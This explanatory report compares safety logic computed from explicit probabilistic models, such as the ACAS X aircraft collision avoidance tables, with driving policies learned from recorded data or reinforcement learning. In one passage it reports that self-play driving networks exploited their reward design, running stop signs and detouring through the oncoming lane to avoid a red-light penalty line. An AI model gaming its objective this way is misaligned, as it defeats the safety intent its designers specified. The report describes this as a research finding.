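# Safety Logic Optimised from an Explicit Model Compared with Safety Learned from Data

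## What does it mean to optimise safety logic, and what does it mean to learn it?

Safety logic is the part of an automatic system that decides when to step in and what to do, such as telling a pilot to climb or braking a car. Engineers long wrote it by hand as rules, but two other methods have since come into use. To optimise safety logic, engineers write down a probabilistic model of the situation, assign a numerical penalty to each bad outcome, and have a computer work out the best action for every case. ACAS X, the newest family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, got its logic this way. To learn it, engineers train a neural network on recorded examples or by trial and error, as the builders of many self-driving systems do. Both methods produce a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can be in. Someone checking an optimised policy can examine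 the model and penalties it was computed from, whereas someone checking a learned policy has the network and the examples or trials it was trained on.

### A car at a blind crossing

Suppose a car is approaching a crossroads with a tall hedge on one corner. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next: the car's distance from the crossing, its speed, and whether a cyclist is coming behind the hedge. The *actions* are to brake, hold speed or speed up. A *transition model* gives the probability of each next state after each action. A *cost function* assigns a number to how bad each outcome is, such as 1,000 for hitting a cyclist and 3 for a needless stop. (A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) These four make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, provided that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving the MDP means finding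 the policy with the lowest expected total cost. The standard method is *dynamic programming*, which starts from the end, with the car through the crossing or in a collision, and works backwards to find the best action in every earlier state.

The hedge complicates this, because the car cannot tell which state it is in. An MDP with a hidden state is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. The system now acts on a *belief state*, its current probability distribution over the states it may be in. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, give the update rule, which is Bayes' rule applied at every step:

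$$b'(s') \propto \Pr(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $b$ is the old belief, $a$ the action just taken, $o$ the new observation and $b'$ the new belief. The sum predicts where things have moved, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using what the sensors detected.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a cyclist behind the hedge, and the car's camera would detect a cyclist 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the camera detects nothing, the estimated chance of a cyclist drops to 0.03/0.93, or about 3.2%. Suppose also that driving on would hit a cyclist who is there one time in five, and that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000. Driving on then has an expected penalty of about 6.5, against 3 for stopping, so the car brakes. If a second, independent look also detects nothing, the chance of a cyclist falls to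 about 1% and the expected penalty to about 2, so the car drives on. This one-step calculation leaves out later penalties, which a full solution would count. The need for a second look follows from the probabilities and penalties rather than from a written rule, and with a collision penalty of 2,000 the car would need a third look.

*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) sets out an explicit model for a T-junction without signals. The hidden part of the state is whether the other drivers are holding their speed or changing it. Every quarter of a second, the car picks one of four accelerations, from hard braking at −4 m/s² up to 2 m/s². It receives a reward for getting across, a small penalty for each action and a large penalty for a collision. Raising the small penalty makes crossings quicker but increases the risk of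 a crash. The model leaves out obstructed views, which *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) covers.

The researchers also compared the planner with a simple rule of going when the nearest car is at least 4.5 seconds away. On right turns, both crossed safely every time in a thousand simulations, and the planner was faster. On left turns, the rule had no collisions, while the planner collided in 0.2% of runs. The comparison is slightly unfair to the planner. The researchers chose 4.5 seconds because it gave no collisions in that simulator, while the planner's model assumes drivers who behave differently from the simulator's. Still, optimising from a model does not guarantee better results than a tuned rule.

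### Learning the same behaviour

The other route to a policy for the crossing starts from recordings of people driving through junctions. In *imitation learning*, engineers train a network to copy what the expert did. The plainest version is behaviour cloning, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes its objective as

$$\max_{\theta} \sum \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

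Under this formula, training sets the network's weights $\theta$ so that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the highest possible probability to the action $a_t$ that the driver took, given what had happened so far ($h_t$) and the task ($g$). The formula has no term for cyclists or collisions, so any caution the network learns comes from the caution of the recorded drivers.

In *reinforcement learning*, the network learns without an expert. It acts, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward over time. Training mostly happens in simulation because early attempts go badly and could be dangerous on a real road.

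*End-to-end* describes how much of the system the training covers. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in the narrow sense, the term means a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, which either imitation or reinforcement learning can produce. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term has become overloaded. Many current systems keep distinct internal parts, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene or a grid of occupied space. Guan and colleagues still count these systems as end-to-end when training shapes all those parts to serve the final driving behaviour.

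### Six designs

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Kochenderfer, 2015) sorts design methods by what the designer must supply and what is left to the computer. Six designs are relevant here, listed roughly in order of how much the computer does.

1. Hand-written rules. Engineers try to foresee the situations and write down a response to each. TCAS II, which large airliners have carried since the 1990s, extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines, checks the time to closest approach against thresholds, and picks a climb or a descent. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how hard such logic is to change, since a small edit can shift collision risk and alert rates in ways that are difficult to predict.

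2. A policy solved from an explicit model. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, proposed this for aircraft: people put their effort into the model, and the computer produces the logic. It can do so once, in advance, and store the answers in a table, as with ACAS X. Or it can search afresh from the current belief at each step, as Bouton's car does.

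3. A network trained to copy that policy. The table for unmanned aircraft was too large for existing avionics, so *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a network that approximates it. The model and the costs stay as they were, but what flies is an approximation.

4. A network trained by reinforcement learning inside the explicit model. Engineers still write the simulated world and the rewards, and trial and error takes the place of dynamic programming. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving networks this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with up to 32 simulated vehicles at a time learning in each other's traffic. Reinforcement learning avoids chopping the state space into a grid, which dynamic programming usually requires. For collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues call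 the results often brittle.

5. A planner that searches a learned model. A network learns from recordings to predict what follows from each action, and a planner tries out candidate paths inside those predictions. *ManeuverFlow* (2026) describes one such system, WoTE, which runs its learned model once per candidate and takes the path with the highest score. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) uses predicted futures to re-rank a set of paths that another component has already proposed. A transition model does exist in these systems, but as network weights.

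6. A network trained end to end on recorded data. The recordings carry both the knowledge of how traffic moves and the trade-off between haste and caution. Nobody writes down either one.

### Why the division is not clean

Some designs near the top of this list draw on data, and some near the bottom draw on engineering knowledge.

Explicit models are also estimated from data. To test ACAS X, engineers needed a probabilistic model that generates realistic close encounters between aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that the engineers built this encounter model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They picked out the encounters and fitted two Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another. One describes how an encounter begins, and the other how it develops from moment to moment. Algorithms can find both the structure of such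 networks and the numbers in them. Temizer and colleagues drew 15,000 test encounters from a model built from the same kind of data. The transition model used to optimise the ACAS X logic is simpler. It draws accelerations from a bell curve and includes a random delay before the pilot responds, but Kochenderfer and colleagues expected engineers to infer models of this sort from operational records too. Where records are missing, as for new kinds of aircraft, engineers rely on expert judgement.

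*System identification* is the control engineering term for fitting a dynamic model to recorded trajectories. In the simplest case, Zhu explains, the model is $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is random noise, and least squares finds the matrices $A$ and $B$. Replacing the matrices with a neural network gives the kind of learned model that WoTE searches. An explicit model therefore differs from a learned one partly in degree, with a few named quantities instead of millions of unnamed ones.

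Learned policies are also trained on objectives that people write. Sisask and colleagues list all eight of their reward terms, which penalise crossing the stop line at a red light but not ignoring a stop sign. They left out a stop-sign penalty deliberately, because their map merges stop signs with the far more common yield signs and they did not want needless stops. On a standard driving benchmark, the trained cars ran stop signs. The team watched 117 of these violations, and in 62% there was no other vehicle that the car had to deal with. The cars also ran red lights, despite the penalty. The penalised line spans only the lane that enters the junction, and in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and gone around the line. A careful reader of the reward list could have predicted the stop-sign violations, but would also have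 needed to know how the simulator draws its lines to predict the detour.

Perhaps, then, one could recover the missing model from a trained network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for a sufficiently capable agent this is possible. Their procedure gives the agent either-or choices between goals. Its picks reveal which goal has the better chance of success, and from enough picks one can calculate the transition probabilities. If the agent comes within a fraction $\delta$ of the best achievable success rate on goals of up to $n$ sub-goals, the error in a transition probability $P$ is at most

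$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where part of the state is hidden.

Rare events are the problem for safety logic. If a transition has probability 0.001 and an agent performs within 10% of the best possible on goals made up of 101 sub-goals, the bound allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not have learned the unlikely transitions. Collision avoidance systems exist to handle those transitions. Richens and colleagues also show that no model can be extracted from an agent that looks only one step ahead. The extraction procedure also needs an agent that accepts many different goals, so it cannot be applied to a network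 built for one fixed job.

The objective is harder still to recover. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers splitting a policy into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A car that brakes at the hedge might be trying to avoid a crash and choosing well, or trying to crash and always choosing the worst action for that goal. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some of the simplest splits are degenerate, and any sensible split has a counterpart of similar complexity with the reward reversed. The paper was written with human behaviour in mind, but its basic theorem covers policies in general. Observing a system's behaviour, for however long, therefore cannot establish its objective without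 some further assumption.

### What separates the two ends

The useful distinction between optimised and learned safety logic is whether someone can read the assumptions and the objective separately from the behaviour. With optimised logic, they can. The 2010 proposal by Kochenderfer and colleagues gives an encounter a penalty of 1 if the aircraft come into conflict, plus $\lambda$ if the system alerts, so an outsider can look up $\lambda$ and object to it. An end-to-end network trained on recordings also has a readable training objective, but that objective only rewards agreement with the recorded drivers. The weight those drivers gave to avoiding a collision is implicit in the data, where no one can look it up.

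This is a claim about what goes into the policy, and it does not make the policy itself readable. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that an engineer might not be able to follow the optimised logic directly, so confidence would have to rest on the method that produced it. Hand-written rules have nearly the opposite problem. A patient reader can follow TCAS II line by line, but Kochenderfer and colleagues found in it "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost".

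Four practical matters depend on where a design falls between optimised and learned logic. The first is auditability, meaning what an inspector can check before the system goes into service and what only testing can reveal. The second is error propagation, or how a wrong number in a model or a gap in a set of recordings leads to a wrong action. The third is how many needless alarms one prevented collision is worth, which someone may decide openly, or by default when they choose whose driving to record. The fourth is regulatory acceptance, for which aviation and road authorities have had to decide what evidence is enough.

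## How is safety logic computed from an explicit model?

ACAS X is the best documented case of safety logic computed from a model. Its design is easiest to understand by comparison with TCAS II, the rule-based system it is due to replace.

### The rules in TCAS II

TCAS II estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed, and does the same for the gap in altitude. If both times fall below a threshold, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to the pilot such as "climb". The US Federal Aviation Administration's TCAS II booklet, hosted on SKYbrary, lists thresholds of 15 seconds just above 1,000 feet, 25 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. Extra rules cover aircraft that close so slowly that they could get close without crossing the time threshold.

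TCAS II then chooses between a climb and a descent. It extends the intruder's path in a straight line and calculates where its own aircraft would be after a standard climb and after a standard descent. Both projections assume that the pilot reacts after five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of *g* and then holds a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. The system takes the direction that gives more vertical separation, unless that means crossing the intruder's altitude and the other direction gives enough separation, which is 350 feet at altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet.

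Finally, TCAS II sets the strength of the advisory by picking the mildest instruction in the chosen direction that still gives the required separation, so a climbing aircraft may only have to level off. The system keeps checking the projection as the encounter develops and can strengthen or reverse the advisory.

The standard projection assumes that the pilot reacts to an advisory within five seconds. A level aircraft that gets its advisory 25 seconds before closest approach then moves about 460 feet vertically by that point. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react, it moves only about 335 feet, which is less than the rules require.

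Each departure from the assumed behaviour needed its own rule. After version 7.0 entered service, engineers found a weakness in encounters where two nearby aircraft were both climbing or both descending and only one pilot was following the advisory. Some crews also responded to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster, although the instruction always meant to reduce vertical speed. Version 7.1 added a reversal rule for the first problem and changed the spoken message to "Level off, level off" for the second. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated these changes in more than eight million simulated encounters. Developing and validating version 7.1 took nearly six years, according to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*.

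### Writing down the model

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a full prototype of the method that became ACAS X. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) describes ACAS X itself during its development. Both use the same five state variables, divided into a grid so that a computer can list every state.

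| Variable | Meaning | 2011 prototype | ACAS X in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | 21 values, ±1,000 ft | 31 values, ±4,000 ft |
| $\dot h_0$ | Own vertical speed | 21 values, ±2,500 ft/min | 25 values, ±10,000 ft/min |
| $\dot h_1$ | Intruder's vertical speed | 21 values, ±2,500 ft/min | 25 values, ±10,000 ft/min |
| $\tau$ | Seconds until the aircraft meet horizontally | 41 values, 0–40 s | 41 values, 0–40 s |
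| $s_{RA}$ | Current advisory and the pilot's response to it | 23 values | 19 values |
| All states | Product of the rows above | 8.7 million | 15 million |

The system picks an action once a second. The prototype can issue no advisory, order a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, or strengthen or reverse an earlier order. ACAS X adds milder advisories such as "do not climb", because its designers kept its advisories similar to those of TCAS II to limit retraining.

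The transition model must cover what both aircraft might do next. The intruder receives a random vertical acceleration every second, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². The system's own aircraft does the same until its pilot responds to an advisory. Because a computer cannot add up infinitely many accelerations, the prototype uses five representative cases. Neither aircraft accelerates in the first case, which has a weight of one third. One aircraft accelerates up or down in each of the other four, which have a weight of one sixth each.

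The simplest version of the prototype kept the fixed five-second pilot delay. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos then replaced it with a probability. In each second after a first advisory, the pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond, and after a changed advisory the chance is one in four. The average delays are still five and three seconds, but about 16% of modelled pilots have not responded to a first advisory after ten seconds. A good policy must therefore allow for slow pilots without assuming that every pilot is slow.

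The designers next set the costs. In the prototype, a near mid-air collision (NMAC), defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs 1. An alert costs 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthening 0.009. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of 0.0001, so that advisories end once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose these numbers "somewhat arbitrarily". By 2013 ACAS X had about twenty cost entries, and its developers had tuned them over several rounds.

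After a second of simulated flight, the new state rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so the method divides the probability among neighbouring points. If the new relative altitude is 130 feet and the grid has points at 100 and 200, it assigns 70% of the probability to 100 feet and 30% to 200 feet. Doing the same along every dimension gives the transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ from one grid state to another.

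### Solving it backwards

Dynamic programming starts at the moment the aircraft meet, when $\tau = 0$. There the cost needs no prediction: it is 1 if the altitude gap is under 100 feet and 0 otherwise. One second earlier, the computer takes each state and each action, and averages the costs of the states that could follow. The rule for $k$ seconds before the meeting is the Bellman equation:

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

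Here $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of the action, and $J_{k-1}(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state onwards, computed in the previous round. The bracket is the expected cost of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Forty rounds cover the whole encounter, including every later chance to strengthen, reverse or cancel the advisory, without listing every possible flight path.

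The computer stores the value of the bracket for every state and every available action in a logic table. The prototype's table took up 263 megabytes, and one processor core computed it in under a minute.

When engineers plot slices of the table, they see patterns that nobody wrote in as rules. An aircraft that is already climbing sometimes gets a climb advisory even though the intruder is slightly above, because there is no time left to turn the climb into a descent. With the fixed pilot delay, the system never issues a first alert in the last five seconds, because such an alert could not change the outcome in the model and would only add 0.01 to the cost. A real pilot might react in three seconds, so the fixed delay is a wrong assumption. Late alerts return once the model gives some probability to quick responses.

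### Why the best action can be to wait

When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some distance apart, the system often does not issue an alert, even though this geometry looks the most dangerous.

For example, suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01, and let $p$ be the probability of a collision if nobody acts. Alerting now cuts that probability to $p/10$, so its expected cost is $0.01 + 0.1p$. If waiting is impossible, the only alternative is to stay silent, which has an expected cost of $p$. Alerting is then better when $p$ exceeds $0.01/0.9$, or about 1.1%.

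Now let the system wait one step. With equal chance, the intruder has by then moved out of the way and the risk is zero, or it has kept coming and the risk is $2p$. A late alert is less effective, and cuts $2p$ only to $0.4p$. The plan of waiting, and alerting only if the risk has risen, has an expected cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 + 0.4p) = 0.005 + 0.2p$$

Alerting at once is better than waiting only when $p$ exceeds 5%. Below about 0.6%, even a late alert is not worthwhile. Between these values, the best plan is to wait and then decide whether to alert.

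At $p = 3\%$, alerting now has an expected cost of 0.013 and waiting has 0.011, so the optimised system waits. Waiting halves the number of alerts but doubles the collision probability from 0.3% to 0.6%. This trade-off results entirely from the cost of an alert. In this example, the threshold for alerting at once is five times that cost, so an alert cost of 0.001 would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.5%.

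Many earlier designs alerted whenever the probability of a conflict passed a fixed limit. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* that such designs ignore the consequences of delaying an alert. The Bellman equation accounts for them automatically, because the expected outcome of not alerting yet includes the option of alerting later.

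A simulated head-on encounter in the 2011 work shows how the optimised logic differs from TCAS II. The intruder was climbing. After 4 seconds, TCAS II projected both paths in straight lines and ordered a climb to pass above it. Ten seconds later the projection had changed, and TCAS II ordered a descent instead. The intruder then levelled off and began to descend too, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart vertically. The optimised logic gave no order for the first 15 seconds. By then a descent had an expected cost of 0.012, against 0.013 for giving no order and 0.020 for a climb. It ordered a descent, strengthened the order 8 seconds later, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart. The researchers picked this encounter as an illustration, so it doesn't measure overall safety, but it shows how small the differences in expected cost can be when the system acts.

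### Adding the horizontal plane

The five-variable model treats $\tau$ as known, but this is true only if the aircraft fly straight at each other at constant speed, and real aircraft turn. A direct model of a three-dimensional encounter needs seven variables, which makes it impractical to solve on a reasonably fine grid.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos got round this by splitting the problem. The advisories they consider change only vertical motion, so horizontal motion can run as a separate random process that no action affects. One calculation solves the vertical problem for each possible value of $\tau$, as above. Another finds $D_k$, the probability that the intruder will first come within 500 feet horizontally in exactly $k$ seconds. In flight, the system combines the two:

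$$J(s,a) = D_{>K}(s_u)\, J_{>K}(s_c,a) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} D_k(s_u)\, J_k(s_c,a)$$

The vertical state is $s_c$ and the horizontal state is $s_u$. The first term covers encounters in which the intruder does not come that close within the planning horizon of $K$ seconds ($K = 39$ in the prototype). Separating the vertical and horizontal states cuts storage from over a terabyte to about 500 megabytes.

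The computed logic works only as far as the model's assumptions hold. The vertical calculation stops when the intruder first comes within 500 feet horizontally ($\tau = 0$), on the assumption that the encounter is usually decided by then. Two aircraft on nearly parallel paths can stay that close for many seconds, and the basic model gives no reason to issue an advisory during that time. The researchers had to add steps at $\tau = 0$ so that the system would still alert in such cases.

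### From the table to an advisory

The real state nearly always falls between grid points, so the system interpolates by averaging each action's stored costs at the surrounding points, giving nearer points more weight. It then picks the action with the lowest average cost. It cannot average the actions because no sensible action lies halfway between "climb" and "descend".

The system does not know the real state exactly either. In the sensor model for TCAS, the error in an intruder's bearing has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Whether the pilot has begun to respond is also hidden, and the system has to infer it from the aircraft's own vertical speed. ACAS X therefore works with a belief state, in the form of a set of possible states with weights. To choose an action from it, ACAS X uses a method called QMDP:

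$$\pi(b) = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\, J(s,a)$$

The system looks up the cost of each action in every state it might be in, weights those costs by the belief $b(s)$, and takes the action with the lowest average. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the intruder will pass clear and a 40% chance that it will not. Silence has a cost of 0 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, while a descent has a cost of 0.01 in the first and 0.03 in the second. The average cost is 0.04 for silence and 0.018 for a descent, so QMDP chooses the descent, whereas a system that considered only the more likely state would stay silent.

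QMDP is an approximation, because the table comes from an MDP in which the state is always visible. The weighting accounts for current uncertainty, but the stored costs assume that all uncertainty will disappear in one second, whatever the system does, so gathering information has no value. At the blind crossing, a human driver might creep forward to see past the hedge. QMDP assigns no value to the better view, because its costs assume the view will clear anyway. Asmar calls QMDP a poor approximation when actions can significantly reduce uncertainty about the state.

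Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected the approximation to work well for aircraft because the sensors get much the same view of the intruder whether the aircraft climbs or descends, so there is little information to gain by choosing one over the other. The approximation can still make waiting look better than it is, because the stored costs are calculated as if the sensors will be perfect in the next second, when they will still be noisy.

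The table leaves out some requirements, many of them because they depend on the recent past and each remembered quantity would add a state variable. ACAS X handles these requirements with *online costs*, which it adds to the table's values in flight. In the 2013 version, every advisory has an infinite cost below 900 feet above the ground for a descending aircraft and below 1,100 feet for a climbing one. The two limits differ so that advisories do not flicker on and off around a single altitude. A reversal within ten seconds of the last advisory adds a cost of 0.05. Because an NMAC has a cost of 0.65 in that version, this is equivalent to a nearly 8% probability of an NMAC. The system also blocks all advisories for the first three seconds of tracking an intruder, while its estimates settle.

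These additions are practical, but they weaken the claim that the policy is optimal. The table's costs are calculated on the assumption that every later action will be available on the terms in the model. If an online cost later blocks a reversal, the earlier decision relied on an option that did not exist. The system that flies is thus an optimised table with hand-set penalties added, some of which work just like the old rules.

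### When both aircraft have a system

Two aircraft that both climb may be worse off than two that do nothing. In principle, one could coordinate them by solving a single joint MDP whose actions are pairs, such as "one climbs, the other descends". Each aircraft would look up the best pair and carry out its own action.

This works if both aircraft have the same information about the encounter. With noisy sensors, each may conclude that it is the higher one. In one simulated case, both aircraft descended and passed 15 feet apart vertically. Across 500,000 encounters with realistic sensor noise, the joint policy led to about 165 NMACs per million encounters, compared with 14 for TCAS II. A much cruder scheme reduced the rate to 7. In this scheme, each aircraft uses the ordinary table, which assumes the other will not cooperate, and one must then choose an action compatible with the other's.

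ACAS X adopted the cruder scheme, which also lets it work with aircraft that still carry TCAS II. The aircraft with the lower transponder address leads and sends the follower a "do not climb" or "do not descend" instruction. The follower then adds a very large online cost to every action that breaks the instruction. Asmar tested refinements, including one that makes the leader respect the follower's advisory if the follower alerted first. The risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, was 0.053 with no coordination, 0.0066 with the basic scheme and 0.0019 with all the refinements.

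Asmar also tried building coordination into the table by adding a state variable for the other aircraft's instructions. The optimisation could then account for the restrictions in advance, which is not possible with online costs. The table grew from 15 million to 75 million states, and the risk ratio improved by about 1%.

Horizontal advisories are harder to coordinate because two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, while in an overtaking encounter they should turn opposite ways. Katz and colleagues describe how ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, handles this. Engineers solved a second MDP whose actions are the coordination messages, and the lead aircraft looks up its message in the resulting table.

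### Several intruders

A second intruder adds at least two variables to the model, its relative altitude and its vertical speed. On the prototype's grid each takes 21 values, so the number of states rises 441-fold, from 8.7 million to 3.9 billion. A third intruder multiplies the number of states by 441 again. The method's general weakness is that the table grows exponentially with the number of variables.

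ACAS X avoids the larger table by treating each intruder separately and then combining the costs. For each action it takes the worst cost over all intruders, and it chooses the action whose worst cost is lowest. Figures from a simulated encounter in the 2011 work show why the method of combining matters:

| Action | Cost for intruder 1 | Cost for intruder 2 | Worst | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.00595 | 0.00100 | 0.00595 | 0.00695 |
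| Climb | 0.00741 | 0.00100 | 0.00741 | 0.00841 |
| No advisory | 0.00601 | 0 | 0.00601 | 0.00601 |

Taking the worst cost leads to a descent, whereas adding the costs leads to no alert, because the sum counts the cost of the same alert twice. Intruder 2 was flying away and posed no real threat, but adding its costs would have delayed the response to intruder 1.

Taking the worst cost can also steer an aircraft into the gap between two intruders, because no single table shows that escaping one means approaching the other. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos list this as a potential issue. Encounters with several intruders are relatively rare, but the researchers say the logic must still handle them.

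### On the road

A vehicle usually encounters several other road users at once. Suppose that a pedestrian can be in any of 400 positions and heading for any of four destinations. That makes 1,600 states for one pedestrian and about 17 billion billion for six. Solving such a model in advance and storing the answers is infeasible.

Researchers have simplified the problem in other ways to run POMDP planners on real vehicles. In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) drove a robotic golf cart among pedestrians whose destinations it did not know. About three times a second, the planner searched ahead from its current belief through a sample of possible futures, instead of consulting a stored table. The POMDP controlled only the speed, and a separate path planner did the steering.

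*Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein, 2017) splits the problem by road user, much as ACAS X does by intruder. The system creates a small POMDP for each vehicle or pedestrian that matters at a junction. Each POMDP produces a recommendation to stop, edge forward or go, and the car follows the most cautious one. The researchers tested the system in simulation and used it on a prototype self-driving car. Adding another pedestrian adds one small POMDP instead of multiplying the number of states by 1,600. However, the model omits how road users affect one another, such as when a van brakes because a pedestrian has stepped out in front of it.

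## How is a safety policy learned from data?

A learned policy can take camera images directly as input, whereas the POMDP planners for roads need another system to first turn the images into each pedestrian's position and speed. Several companies have described driving systems that use such learned policies, and researchers at NVIDIA and Waymo have measured how performance changes with more data or computing power.

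### From camera image to path

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately simple end-to-end network built at the chipmaker NVIDIA. In most of the experiments, the input is a single image from a front camera. The network condenses the image into a list of numbers, then combines that list with the car's speed, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration is changing), and with a navigation instruction such as a right-angle turn in 40 metres. The output is 15 points that trace the car's path over the next three seconds, and a conventional controller follows them. The network is not given the car's past path, because that path predicts the next few seconds so well that the network might have learned to rely on it instead of the image.

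The right answers come with the recordings. For any recorded moment, the answer is the path the human driver then took, so nobody has to mark where the pedestrians are. A standard imitation loss for such a network is the average squared distance between the two paths:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{15}\sum_{t=1}^{15} \big\lVert \hat y_{n,t}(\theta) - y_{n,t} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat y_{n,t}$ is the predicted point $t$ in example $n$, and $y_{n,t}$ is the car's actual position. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce $L$. In an end-to-end network, these include the weights that process pixels. If human drivers slow down near pedestrians, picking out pedestrians in the image reduces the loss, so the network tends to learn to do it.

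NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies the same principle in the format of a language model. Its engineers divide about six seconds of driving into 64 steps, each with an acceleration and a curvature, and round these to a fixed vocabulary. A path then becomes a sentence of 128 "words". The network also produces a short written explanation before the path, and its loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{reason}, a \mid o)\big]$$

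where $o$ is the camera images and recent motion, $a$ is the recorded path, and the reason is an explanation that a human annotator or another AI model wrote for the clip. This is the behaviour cloning objective with its sign reversed and an explanation added.

### Where the caution comes from

Such a network learns caution by copying the recorded drivers, without any line of code or table entry that specifies braking for someone in the road. How well it learns depends on how often each kind of situation appears in the recordings.

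An invented example shows how much the frequency of an event in the training data matters. Suppose the squared error in ordinary driving averages 0.1 m². In one clip in 100,000 a pedestrian steps out, and a network that fails to brake has a squared error of 100 m² on that clip. These failures add only 0.001 m² to the average, so learning to brake reduces the loss no more than a 1% improvement in ordinary driving would. If engineers include the pedestrian clips a hundred times as often, the failures add 0.1 m², as much as all the ordinary driving. Choosing the mix of clips for imitation learning therefore has much the same effect as setting the penalty for a collision directly, as the designers of ACAS X did, whether or not the people who choose the clips think of it that way.

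Real recordings consist mostly of ordinary driving. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turns and 3% was lane changes. Adding two side cameras reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4–5% but left the overall error about the same.

Developers therefore select their data. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's engineers wrote rules to find moments such as the half-second before a car brakes or swerves for a pedestrian or cyclist, and they balanced the number of clips of each type. Human annotators removed clips with illegal or unsafe driving. A learned system can thus still depend on hand-written rules, although these rules only choose examples and never control the car. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

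Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, trains its driving network on data from its own fleet. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic", an AI model that flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates a better manoeuvre for each flagged event, trains the network on it and tests the result in simulation. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its fleet has now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. What counts as good driving in the data therefore depends increasingly on what the Critic flags.

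### Penalties during training

An imitation loss penalises a collision only as a departure from the human path. Developers can add an explicit penalty through reinforcement learning. For Alpamayo-R1, the network proposes a group of paths for the same scene, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Part of the score is

$$r = \lambda_{\text{L2}} \lVert x_{\text{pred}} - x_{\text{expert}}\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{coll}}\, \mathbb{I}[\text{collision}] + \lambda_{\text{jerk}}\, J$$

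The first term measures the distance from the human path, the second applies if the proposed path hits something, and the third measures jerk. The weights $\lambda$ have to be negative for these terms to act as penalties. Two further rewards depend on whether the explanation agrees with the reference explanation, as judged by another AI model, and whether the path does what the explanation describes. Training also penalises drift from the network that imitation produced, and this penalty preserves some of the human drivers' habits.

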